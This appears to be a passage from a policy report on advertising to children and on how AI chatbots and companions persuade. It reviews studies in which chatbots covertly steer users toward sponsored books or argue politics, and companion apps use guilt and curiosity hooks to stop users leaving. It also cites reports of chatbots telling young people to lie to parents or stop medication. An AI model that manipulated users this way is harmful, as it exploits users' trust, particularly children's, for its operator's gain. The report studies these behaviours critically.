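Much advertising has moved online. British spending on online food and drink advertising rose by 450 percent between 2010 and 2017. The television rules may have contributed, but advertisers of all kinds were moving online in those years, and the figure includes advertising for healthy food. Even a television rule that worked perfectly would therefore have covered a shrinking share of the advertising children saw.

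Quebec's law has kept up with these changes better than most because it applies to advertising in every medium. The Office de la protection du consommateur treats a company's logo or mascot as a commercial message in itself, which is the opposite of the British approach to brands. The Office also regards influencers as advertisers if they receive money or free products for a promotion. It says even unpaid praise could count as advertising if it encourages the audience to buy something, but a court might disagree.

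### What the more effective rules had in common

Chile's rules covered both children's programmes and the hours when families watched television together. South Korea's ban similarly applied to children's programmes and to everything shown between 5 and 7 p.m. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues cite a study in which children's exposure fell by 82 percent in the restricted programmes there. That figure leaves out the rest of the schedule, so it is not directly comparable with Chile's 73 percent. Chile's ban still ended too early to cover all the hours between 8 and 11 p.m., when children there did most of their viewing.

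Limits on content helped because they applied to the commercial wherever it ran. Britain restricted child-friendly techniques only during children's airtime. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues describe research that found that, two years later, commercials using them had become rarer during those hours but much more common on television as a whole. Chile banned the techniques at all hours, and their use fell across the schedule.

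The easiest rules to check, such as the American limits on advertising minutes, did not depend on whom the advertiser meant to reach. Regulators could check Chile's daytime ban with only a clock and a list of nutrients. Quebec's test requires more judgement and leads to more disputes, but it can cover things that are not broadcast, such as a water game or a colouring book. A regulator that wants both easy checking and broad coverage probably needs both kinds of rule.

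Finally, outsiders could examine the advertising. Chile's television council gave researchers recordings of complete days of broadcasting. In Britain, Adams and colleagues obtained viewing data for more than a million commercials. They needed this data to find that companies were obeying the rules, yet unhealthy food still made up about the same share of the advertising children saw. No comparable archive exists for advertisements that a website selects for each visitor.

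## How strongly do conversational AI systems persuade, and how do children respond to them?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when a user is already discussing what the operator wants to promote. In one experiment, they nearly tripled the share of adults who chose sponsored books. In another, where they had to bring an argument into conversations about other topics, they barely changed opinions. The evidence on children is less direct. Young children sometimes go along with robots that adults ignore, and young teenagers trust a chatbot more when it talks like a friend. The studies that found this did not test whether a chatbot could sell a child something or change the child's mind.

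### Selling books to adults

Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software had randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

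Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026 and showed its suggestions in a row. The researchers varied how the chatbot handled the sponsored books and how much it told users.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
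| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought were being promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without any label, only 22 percent reported noticing a bias, though they usually named the right books.

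The neutral chatbot did not significantly outperform the search page, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The effect came from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models.

The models praised sponsored books lavishly and tied them to what the user had said. They also talked down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them in a few flat words. Talking down the alternatives was a better predictor than praise of whether users chose a sponsored book. The researchers did not vary these techniques, so they cannot say which ones caused the choice. But the pattern suggests that an inspector would have to read what a chatbot writes about every product, including unsponsored ones.

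The finding on labels matters most for regulation, but it is uncertain. With labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. The drop was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison also spans two experiments, because the labelled version was part of the second, which ran about two weeks after the first. Labels may help somewhat, but they did not help enough, since more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. The low detection score in this group is harder to interpret, because someone who has read an open label may not think of the promotion as a bias.

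Participants could also exchange their book for one dollar, and about two-thirds did, although the average book cost $7.40. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues took as a sign of real conviction. The result may also mean that most participants did not care much which book they got and were therefore easy to steer. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

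The experiment covered one kind of cheap product in a single session. The software also picked the sponsored books at random, so an advertiser who matched books to readers' tastes could be more persuasive.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Chatbots can also change political opinions in a single conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which language models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* describes experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots shifted voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average.

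In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

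Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted opinions by about 21 percentage points and the covert argument by about 1, which was within the margin of error.

One reason is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had shown all users economic news and suggested economic topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

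The rarity of the chatbot's arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Among people who heard the argument at least once, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as people whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

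Timing may have widened the gap. Participants gave their opinions right after the open conversation, but a covert mention might have come weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one in the last week. These groups were not random, but the pattern is what we would expect if the influence fades. In a side experiment, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The chatbot moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

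The covert chatbot was also designed to be restrained. A less restrained one might resemble xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025, when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Even the restrained chatbot had a small drawback for its operator, because its users rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to go on using it.

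### Why selling books worked better

Every participant in the book experiments had come to choose a book, so the chatbot always had an opportunity to promote one. Most of them probably had no opinion of the sponsored titles, whereas the political chatbot argued against views people already held. Choosing one book from a handful is also a small decision, and a percentage of choices cannot be compared directly with a shift on an opinion scale.

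The opportunity to persuade a child therefore depends largely on who raises the subject. A company that secretly wanted to change teenagers' views of a war would probably also have few chances to bring it up. But a child who asks which running shoes to buy, or describes a quarrel with a friend, has already given the system an opening.

### When the user says goodbye

A companion chatbot also has an opportunity to persuade when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in only about 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of chatbot records, though more often in longer conversations. They tested how six popular apps respond to a farewell by having a language model play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

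In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used some emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 percent and Character.ai at 26.5 percent. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, it suggested that it would suffer if the user left. A few replies described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

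The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but no person was leaving, so the figures measure only the apps' behaviour, not their users'. The study also could not establish whether the companies intended the tactics. Some of the clinginess on Character.ai, for example, may come from the users who create its characters.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. A needier reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", led to 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

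The researchers describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, which is accurate but sounds dramatic because people sent almost none after the neutral farewell. People stayed a minute or so longer and spent part of that time asking what the "one more thing" was. They did not stay for enjoyment. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

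A further experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared people who had chatted for five minutes with people who had chatted for fifteen. The promise of one more thing kept both groups chatting equally well, so the tactic evidently works through curiosity and doesn't need a relationship. But fifteen minutes is too short to form much of an attachment, so we can't infer how a plea to stay would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

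In a final experiment, participants read one of the farewells and said how they would react. Needy and forceful farewells made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that had worked best, had no such effect, so a company has little commercial reason to avoid it. All the participants were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future research.

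### Children and robots

Before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, researchers studied social influence by machines mainly with robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but the participant first hears everyone else in the group give the same wrong answer.

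Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people who were secretly working for the researchers, or with three small humanoid robots. Wrong answers from the people made the adults less accurate, but wrong answers from the robots did not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a British primary school, either alone or with the robots. The children did worse when the robots were wrong, and 74 percent of their mistakes on those questions matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched it about half the time.

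The children's accuracy did not fall when the robots answered correctly, so the robots had not simply distracted them. But the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots in. The study also didn't test children with human peers, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as classmates would. Vollmer and colleagues asked whether people would follow a robot's product recommendations more readily than traditional advertising, but they did not test this.

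*Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students' resistance to a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, reports that other research also finds that children under ten tend to conform to robots and that adults often resist. However, *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* cites experiments in which robots swayed adults too.

Some children may also overstate how much they follow a robot. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played a movement game at school with a robot that sometimes made odd gestures. They reported copying the robot more than the videos showed, perhaps because they thought this was the right answer. Questionnaires about children's trust in machines may have the same problem.

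Asch's task measures the wish to fit in, but people also follow others who may know better. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes research that separated these two motives. People gave in to social pressure more from humans than from machines, but they accepted information from computers, robots and humans to a similar degree. Chatbots mostly offer information and advice, so the adults who ignored three small robots might well have listened to a chatbot.

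### Whom children believe

Children trust some people more than others. In a standard experiment, one person names familiar objects correctly and another gets them wrong, and the child then has to learn a new word from one of them. From about the age of four, children prefer the person who was right, according to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. They also prefer people who are nicer, older or more familiar. *Shall I Trust You?* cites an early study in which three-year-olds did not yet favour the accurate person, and links the ability to do so with theory of mind.

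The review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* reports that children feel closer to robots than to objects, but less close to them than to people. Whether children trusted robots more or less than humans depended on the situation and on how researchers measured trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated a robot with thinking abilities as intelligent and good to learn from, and one with feelings as kind. A companion chatbot that sounds both clever and caring may appeal to children for both reasons.

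Children do not necessarily become warier of machines as they grow up. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, cite evidence that older children are less likely to treat a machine as a person but more likely to trust its information. They also cite a study in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of a robot that made mistakes.

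A source's record of accuracy is a sensible reason to trust its facts, but a poor guide to its interests. A chatbot that has answered questions about fractions correctly all year may still recommend a particular pair of shoes because someone paid for the mention. Its correct homework answers could make that recommendation more convincing, although these studies did not test this.

### Teenagers and friend-like chatbots

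Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied how a chatbot's manner affects young teenagers. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot says it cares and is proud of the student, and adds, "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it gives similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentions that AI has no feelings.

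| Teenagers' average rating (out of 5) | Friend-like chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The teenagers more often preferred the friend-like chatbot, and parents were more likely than teenagers to prefer the neutral one. Teenagers who preferred the friend-like version reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other teenagers who expressed a preference. This suggests that a friendly manner appeals most to teenagers who may have fewer people to check the chatbot's advice with, but it does not show that the manner harms anyone.

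Kim and colleagues conclude that a neutral chatbot can be just as helpful while creating less attachment. Their averages don't fit this conclusion very well, since the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. The two chatbots also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of saying that AI has no feelings. The teenagers only read conversations and did not talk to either chatbot, and the researchers did not measure whether they would follow a chatbot's advice.

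### What children mean by a trustworthy chatbot

Ozturk and colleagues asked children to build chatbots instead of judging finished ones. In three American programmes, 115 learners from second grade through high school wrote rules for a chatbot and set sliders for traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits. The software secretly added errors to some of the chatbot's replies so that learners would see that a fluent chatbot can be wrong.

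Elementary and middle school students set their chatbots' confidence at about 2.6 or 2.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, and high school students set it at 2.3. High school students asked for more openness about chatbots' limits. Even students who had learned that chatbots make things up often made their own sound very confident. The youngest students also judged chatbots by how the characters they were based on behaved in stories. One teacher reported that a class could not trust a chatbot based on a character who had eaten somebody's picnic.

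Ten of the 34 chatbots that middle school students built for fun were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student, who had made both a chatbot that gave false answers and one about science, called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". This standard is reasonable for a chatbot you built yourself, but risky for one built by a company, because a sales assistant that reliably sells things would also count as trustworthy.

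The age differences are tentative because the groups were small and took part under different conditions. The 15 high school students participated online, the middle school students attended a two-day camp, and the elementary school students used a simpler version at summer school. The researchers did not interview the elementary school students and relied instead on software records and teachers' reports.

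### From adults, robots and characters to children

None of these studies randomly assigned children to talk to a language model that was trying to persuade them. Vollmer and colleagues' robots gave preset answers, Kim and colleagues' teenagers read transcripts, and Ozturk and colleagues' students built their own chatbots. Estimates of how strongly a chatbot would persuade a child must therefore come from evidence about adults or about other kinds of influence.

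Some inferences from adults to children seem safe. Most adults in the book experiments missed the promotion, and children generally know less about persuasion, so they are unlikely to spot it more often. A small "Sponsored" label is also unlikely to protect children better than it protected adults, because disclosure has helped children little with online videos.

Children might be easier to persuade than adults because they trust the chatbot more, or harder because a persuasive pitch often runs to several paragraphs that an eight-year-old won't read. Velez and colleagues think that open conversations persuade adults because they are long and full of information. If so, these conversations would work better on a fifteen-year-old than on a six-year-old, though a chatbot that speaks aloud in a favourite character's voice might persuade a young child without much information.

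The robot experiments show that a machine can sway young children on a question they could answer correctly alone. But three robots giving the same answer aloud in a classroom put more social pressure on a child than one chatbot on a phone. The experiments with licensed characters show that printing a familiar character, such as Scooby-Doo, on the packet can make a snack somewhat more appealing. A printed character can't reply when a child says no, so those studies can't be used to estimate how much a reply would add.

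Researchers could test some of this without harming anyone. For example, a chatbot could recommend one of several free stickers to children and tell only some of them that the sticker is its favourite.

### Memory, personalisation and flattery

Memory, personalisation and sycophancy could each make a chatbot more persuasive, but researchers have measured only some of the steps.

| Possible link | Evidence | Tested on |
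|---|---|---|
| Instructions to persuade → choosing a product | Large effect in a randomised experiment (Salvi) | Adults |
| Personalised pitch → choosing a product | Correlation only (Salvi) | Adults |
| Longer chat beforehand → staying after goodbye | No difference between 5 and 15 minutes (De Freitas) | Adults |
| Greater trust in the chatbot → larger change of opinion | No clear difference, and trust was not randomised (Velez) | Adults |
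| Friend-like style → trust and closeness | Higher ratings of transcripts (Kim) | Ages 11–15 |
| Friend-like style → following advice or buying | Not measured in these studies | – |
| Memory of earlier sessions → influence | Not isolated in these studies | – |
| Sycophancy → influence | Not isolated in these studies | – |

**Memory** lets a chatbot return to a subject at a well-chosen time. If a child said on Monday that everyone else at school had a certain game, the chatbot could bring the game up on Friday, when the child is bored. Remembering what a child says also makes a chatbot seem more like a friend. Velez and colleagues let participants import personal information from the assistants they already used, but they offered this to every group, so they couldn't measure its effect.

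In the book experiments, users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot tailored its descriptions of sponsored books to them more than its descriptions of the others. The amount of tailoring was left to the chatbot, so it may not have caused these choices. The chatbot may have tailored its descriptions most to people who said a lot about their tastes, and those people may have been easier to persuade anyway.

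**Sycophancy** probably arises partly because developers train models to produce replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. An agreeable chatbot may be more likeable, and so more convincing when it recommends something. It may also strengthen what the user already believes. For a teenager who is already thinking of skipping meals, a friendly chatbot's agreement may be enough. Velez and colleagues could not have detected this strengthening effect, because their covert chatbot argued against people's existing views.

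## Which reasons for restricting advertising apply to AI that persuades through a relationship?

The objection to exploiting a child's trust applies most fully to companion chatbots, out of all the reasons for restricting advertising to children. It holds whenever a company uses a child's attachment for its own gain, even if the child fully understands what the company is doing. The more familiar reason, that young children cannot recognise persuasion, also applies, but it applies less well to teenagers and is hard to extend to influence that nobody intended.

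Suppose that Maya, aged nine, and Leo, aged fifteen, each have a companion in the same app and have talked to it most evenings for months. The app is free, with an optional paid plan. In the course of a week, the companion says five things to each of them:

- It praises a racing game. The game's maker paid for this, and nothing labels it as advertising.
- It suggests upgrading to the paid plan so that they can talk out loud.
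- When the child says it is bedtime, it replies, "Please don't go yet. I'll miss you."
- When the child asks about an election, it says which party it would vote for.
- It urges the child to do some maths homework because there is a test the next day.

The praise for the game is a paid recommendation. The suggestion to upgrade and the plea to stay promote the provider's own service or more time in the app. Nobody sponsors the political opinion or the advice about homework. A labelled advertisement beside the chat would be similar enough to a television commercial that most of the old arguments for restricting advertising would apply with little change.

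*Children as Consumers* (Paine 1983) argues that companies should not direct television commercials at young children. Paine treated this as a question of ethics, separate from the law. A practice can be wrong even if it is legal, and even if banning it would be unwise. The reasons below are also moral arguments, and a law would need further support.

### The child cannot recognise the intent

This argument has three premises: a company is trying to change what a child wants or does, the child cannot recognise this, and it is unfair to try to influence people who cannot recognise that you are doing so. If all three are true, the company should not try to persuade that child.

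They are all true of the paid praise for the game for Maya, and probably for Leo too, since most adults in the book experiments missed unlabelled promotion. The upgrade is easier to recognise, and at nine Maya probably knows somebody wants her parents' money. She may not realise that the offer to talk out loud is meant to make her want the paid plan. Leo very likely does, so here the argument supports protecting only Maya.

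Both children understand that the companion is asking them to stay, but they may not see who benefits. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, three carried advertisements, and all but the wellbeing app Flourish sold paid extras, so a longer conversation could earn the provider money. A child would have to know something about how apps earn money to see the plea as commercial.

The political opinion may not meet the first premise, because perhaps nobody is trying to change the child's mind. The homework advice does not meet the second, because its purpose is obvious.

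Some philosophers think recognising persuasive intent matters less than this argument implies. *Ethics of Business Ads Directed at Children* holds that advertising aimed at children is necessarily manipulative, because they cannot yet make free and informed decisions about what to buy. Paine also thought that recognising persuasive intent was only part of what a responsible buyer needs. Paine's child knew that five dollars was too much for a trinket, but thought it was too much for a piano too. Maya might spot the sales pitch for the paid plan and still not know whether the price is reasonable.

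### The seller exploits the child's trust

The argument from trust has three premises: the child trusts the speaker because of a relationship, a company uses this trust for its own gain, and doing so without regard for the child's interests is wrong. None of these premises depends on what the child recognises. The FCC relied partly on this argument when it banned host-selling in 1974.

There is good reason to accept the first premise. According to survey figures in a university lecturer's outline of Paine's essay, 70 percent of three-year-olds and 60 percent of seven-year-olds trusted a character in a commercial as much as their mother. Most also thought the character liked them. Very young children tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

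*Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026) cites a study that found similar beliefs about a voice assistant among children aged six to ten. In that study, 65 percent thought the assistant could be a friend, 41 percent would trust it with a secret, and 48 percent thought it would be good to spend time with when lonely. The study was published in 2021, before companions like Maya's were common. A companion that remembers a child's troubles may well earn more trust than a voice assistant does.

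The second premise holds for the paid praise, the upgrade and the plea to stay, and it applies to Leo as much as to Maya. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a system's apparent concern can influence a user who sees it as a friend. Radesky and colleagues worry that a provider could let a child become attached to a chatbot and then charge for access. The upgrade in the example is a mild version of this, because the companion offers more closeness for a fee. A labelled advertisement beside the chat relies less on the child's trust because it is not presented as the companion's own words.

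Paine objected to advertising to children mainly because a company treats them as instruments for its own profit, rather than because of lost money. Paine considered this disrespectful even when the parents refuse to buy, and so rejected the defense that advertising does no harm as long as parents decide what to buy.

How far the argument from trust applies to the political opinion depends on whether the provider has a stake in that opinion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents subjects sensitive to China, and that xAI's Grok had an instruction limiting what it said about Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. If the provider had set up Leo's companion to favour a party that the provider's owner supports, the argument would apply in full, even though there is no product for sale. The companion also relies on the children's trust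 when it urges them to do their homework, but it does so for their benefit.

### The product is harmful

This argument has three premises: a product harms children, the message leads them to use more of it, and they cannot weigh the harm for themselves. FTC staff argued this way about sugary foods in 1978. The conclusion depends on the product, so it has little bearing on AI companions in general.

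The racing game may be harmless, or it may sell loot boxes, which are random prizes that players pay for or earn. Even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes most of the proposed limits on children's chatbots, criticizes such features. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) says they target children's inability to understand that someone is manipulating them into spending money or more time.

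In the examples of the upgrade and the plea to stay, the product is the companion itself. Heavy users of companions may be worse off than other people, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people who are already isolated may seek out companions, so observational studies alone cannot show that companions harm their users. This difficulty does not arise when a companion keeps a nine-year-old up past bedtime, because everyone agrees that children need sleep.

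This argument does not apply to the political opinion, because there is no product. But harm is a reason to restrict advice whether or not the advice promotes anything. Radesky and colleagues refer to reports of chatbots telling young people how to hide the smell of alcohol or to stop taking medication, and such advice is just as dangerous when nobody has paid for it.

### The message sets the child against the parent

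One argument for restricting television advertising to children was that commercials lead children to pester their parents for products, and they quarrel when the parents refuse. Paine cited a study in which children who watched many Saturday-morning commercials argued more with their parents than children who watched few. Critics replied that children learn something from such quarrels, but Paine did not address this.

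The paid praise and the upgrade can cause the same quarrels. Maya is more likely than Leo to need her parents to pay, so the argument applies mainly to her.

A companion can also compete with the family for the child's loyalty, which cereal advertisers had no reason to do. In Axios' *AI companions* (2026), the researcher Pilyoung Kim describes chatbots telling children things such as "I understand better than your brother". Kim says this gives children the impression that an AI relationship is better than a human one. Radesky and colleagues mention reports of chatbots instructing young people to lie to their parents. The companion's plea for Maya to stay is less blatant, but if her father has just told her to go to bed, she would have to disobey him to comply.

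Leo's parents may dislike the party the companion prefers, but that is a weak reason to stop the companion from expressing that preference. A fifteen-year-old is entitled to hear views that his parents reject, and he will hear them at school anyway. ITIF adds that some young people use chatbots to discuss health or sexuality because they do not feel safe raising these subjects at home. Giving parents a veto over every idea would leave those children worse off.

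### The company profiles the child

A chatbot's provider can know what a child likes, what worries her and when she is bored, whereas a television company knew roughly how many children were watching but nothing about any one of them. The argument is that the provider uses this knowledge to choose what will persuade a particular child, that the child can neither see this nor do the same in return, and that exploiting such an imbalance is unfair.

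Radesky and colleagues give the example of an AI "gaming buddy" that learns when a young person is most susceptible to pressure to buy. Kopp argues that a system can infer from the current conversation how a user is likely to respond, act on that inference and then discard it, so that privacy laws written for stored data only partly cover the practice. It is unclear how far companies do this with children.

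ITIF replies that critics misunderstand targeted advertising. In most cases, it says, companies sell advertisers the chance to reach a type of customer without handing over anyone's personal data. This is a fair answer to people who fear that companies sell children's data, but it does not address the argument about unfairness. If an advertisement reaches Maya on Friday evening because that is when she gives in, keeping her name from the advertiser does not help her. The same applies to a labelled advertisement beside the chat if the system chose it based on what she had just typed.

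If profiling alone is the objection, the argument also rules out good uses of personal knowledge. The advice about homework is useful because the companion remembers the test tomorrow, and a good tutor knows where a pupil is weak. Whether profiling is wrong depends on what the company uses the knowledge for. Profiling is therefore better understood as making other wrongs worse, especially the exploitation of trust.

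### Childhood should be a time for forming one's own wants

Paine's deepest objection was that young children cannot yet choose well. A responsible buyer can ask whether a desire is worth having, and so form what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Paine argued that young children have only a rudimentary ability to do this. They also have trouble imagining that they will want different things next year, and lack the self-control to act on second thoughts.

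Advertisers argued that commercials give children information suited to their age and the same access to the market as adults. Paine answered that this defense treats a child as an independent consumer who differs from adults only in taste. *Appendix H Children and Marketing*, part of a British government review, describes childhood as a space where children discover their capacities and learn to be consumers and citizens without being exploited, and says that this requires some places free of commercial promotion.

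The argument is that children should have the chance to form wants they can later stand by. They cannot yet examine the wants others give them, so companies should not cultivate those wants for profit.

Kimmel (1984), in *Advertising in arcadia*, replied that Paine's concerns had merit but that the core of the arguments failed. Kimmel also suspected that children are less badly off than they seem to adults who try to take a child's view. Any argument of this kind faces the difficulty that no child forms wants alone, since parents push vegetables and friends push football. The objection therefore has to be that a company shapes the child's wants for its own ends, which is close to the argument from trust.

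Paine was writing about young children, "certainly" those under eight. Leo can reflect on whether he really wants a racing game, provided he knows that someone is promoting it. But he is still working out what he believes and what he expects of a friend. A companion that is always available and never in a bad mood could change those expectations, and he would have little to compare it with.

Leo's political views are a less clear case, because people form such views partly by hearing other people's. Adults barely changed their minds after weeks of occasional covert argument from a chatbot, so one opinion that Leo asked for probably matters little. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* predicts that companions will be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they know their users intimately and users are attached to them. This is reasonable, but the experiments so far have not tested it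 on teenagers.

### The five remarks compared

The table gives a verdict on each remark, naming the child or children for whom the reason holds.

| Reason | Paid praise for a game | Upgrade | Plea to stay | Political opinion | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recognise the intent | Both | Maya | Maya, perhaps Leo | Unclear | Neither |
| Exploits trust | Both | Both | Both | Only if the provider has a stake | Neither |
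| Harmful product | Depends on the game | Depends on the companion | Both, at bedtime | Neither | Neither |
| Sets child against parent | Mainly Maya | Mainly Maya | Both | Weak for both | Neither |
| Profiling | Both, if tailored | Both, if tailored | Both, if tailored | Only if tailored to persuade | Neither |
| Forming one's own wants | Both, as it is hidden | Mainly Maya | Both | Weak for both | Neither |

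The reasons overlap, so counting how many apply to a remark does not measure how objectionable it is. Still, the case against the plea to stay is at least as strong as the case against the paid praise for the game. The plea has no outside sponsor and mentions nothing for sale, so a rule that covered only paid promotion would not apply to it.

### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

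A commercial interrupts a programme, while a chatbot usually answers something the child has said. This matters for the political opinion, which neither child would have heard without asking. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts saw more risk when the AI started or escalated an exchange beyond what the young person intended, and less when it matched the young person's expectations. By that standard, the plea to stay is the worst of the five remarks, because it comes just after the child has said goodbye.

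If Maya asks which game she would enjoy, her question does not excuse the paid praise, because she wanted advice and not an answer that someone else had paid for. Her request arguably makes the hidden payment worse, since people are less guarded about help they have requested.

**Some persuasion serves the child.** Almost nobody would object to the advice about homework, and a companion that could never urge a child to do anything would be of little use. Radesky and colleagues suggest a workable distinction. They accept warmth that serves a specific goal, such as effective tutoring, but not attempts to build attachment for its own sake.

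A companion with a good goal can still manipulate, though. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a meal. The companion could tell Leo that it will be heartbroken if he fails his test. He might do the homework, but guilt about a chatbot's feelings is a bad reason to learn algebra. Klenk leaves open whether a good result can justify manipulation. With children, it seems safer to expect a companion to give the real reason, here the test.

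**Perhaps nobody is trying to persuade.** If a chatbot produced a plea to stay because similar sentences were common in its training text, a child who looks for a persuader's motive will not find one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Klenk thinks hidden influence is the wrong test, because an estate agent who fills a kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies is manipulating house buyers even if they know exactly why the agent did it. Defining manipulation as hidden also encourages us to train victims to spot it, when it would be better to regulate the people responsible. The same criticism could apply to relying on advertising literacy.

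Klenk also rejects definitions that require an intention to trick someone. In Klenk's example, a company runs software that tries several versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. The winning version may trap customers, although nobody at the company planned this. Klenk therefore proposes an indifference criterion, under which influence is manipulative if it is aimed at an effect and the method was not chosen in order to show people the reasons that matter to them.

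On this view, the plea to stay is manipulative if the provider trained the companion to prolong conversations and the training preserved the plea because it had that effect, even though no employee wrote it. An unsponsored political opinion is harder to classify, because it may not be aimed at any effect. Klenk admits that the criterion needs more work and might classify everything a generative model writes as manipulative. One suggested check is to compare what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to give the user reasons. The comparison is easy for the plea to stay, because a system with that aim would probably have said goodnight.

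*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that we can attribute an intention or incentive to an AI system based on its designers, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects may be the most useful of these for companions. A provider that has read in its own usage figures that pleading keeps children online can hardly claim that it did not foresee this effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that Flourish shows a companion can work without such pleas, which makes them a design choice.

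**Adults are susceptible too.** If most adults don't notice that a chatbot's recommendation is paid, the argument from recognition supports a rule for everyone and gives no special reason to protect Maya. The argument from trust also covers adults, who can love a companion as much as a child can. As with television advertising, a rule for children alone has to rest on how they differ from adults. With companions, one difference is that children depend on parents who cannot hear the conversation.

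### Should companions be free of commerce?

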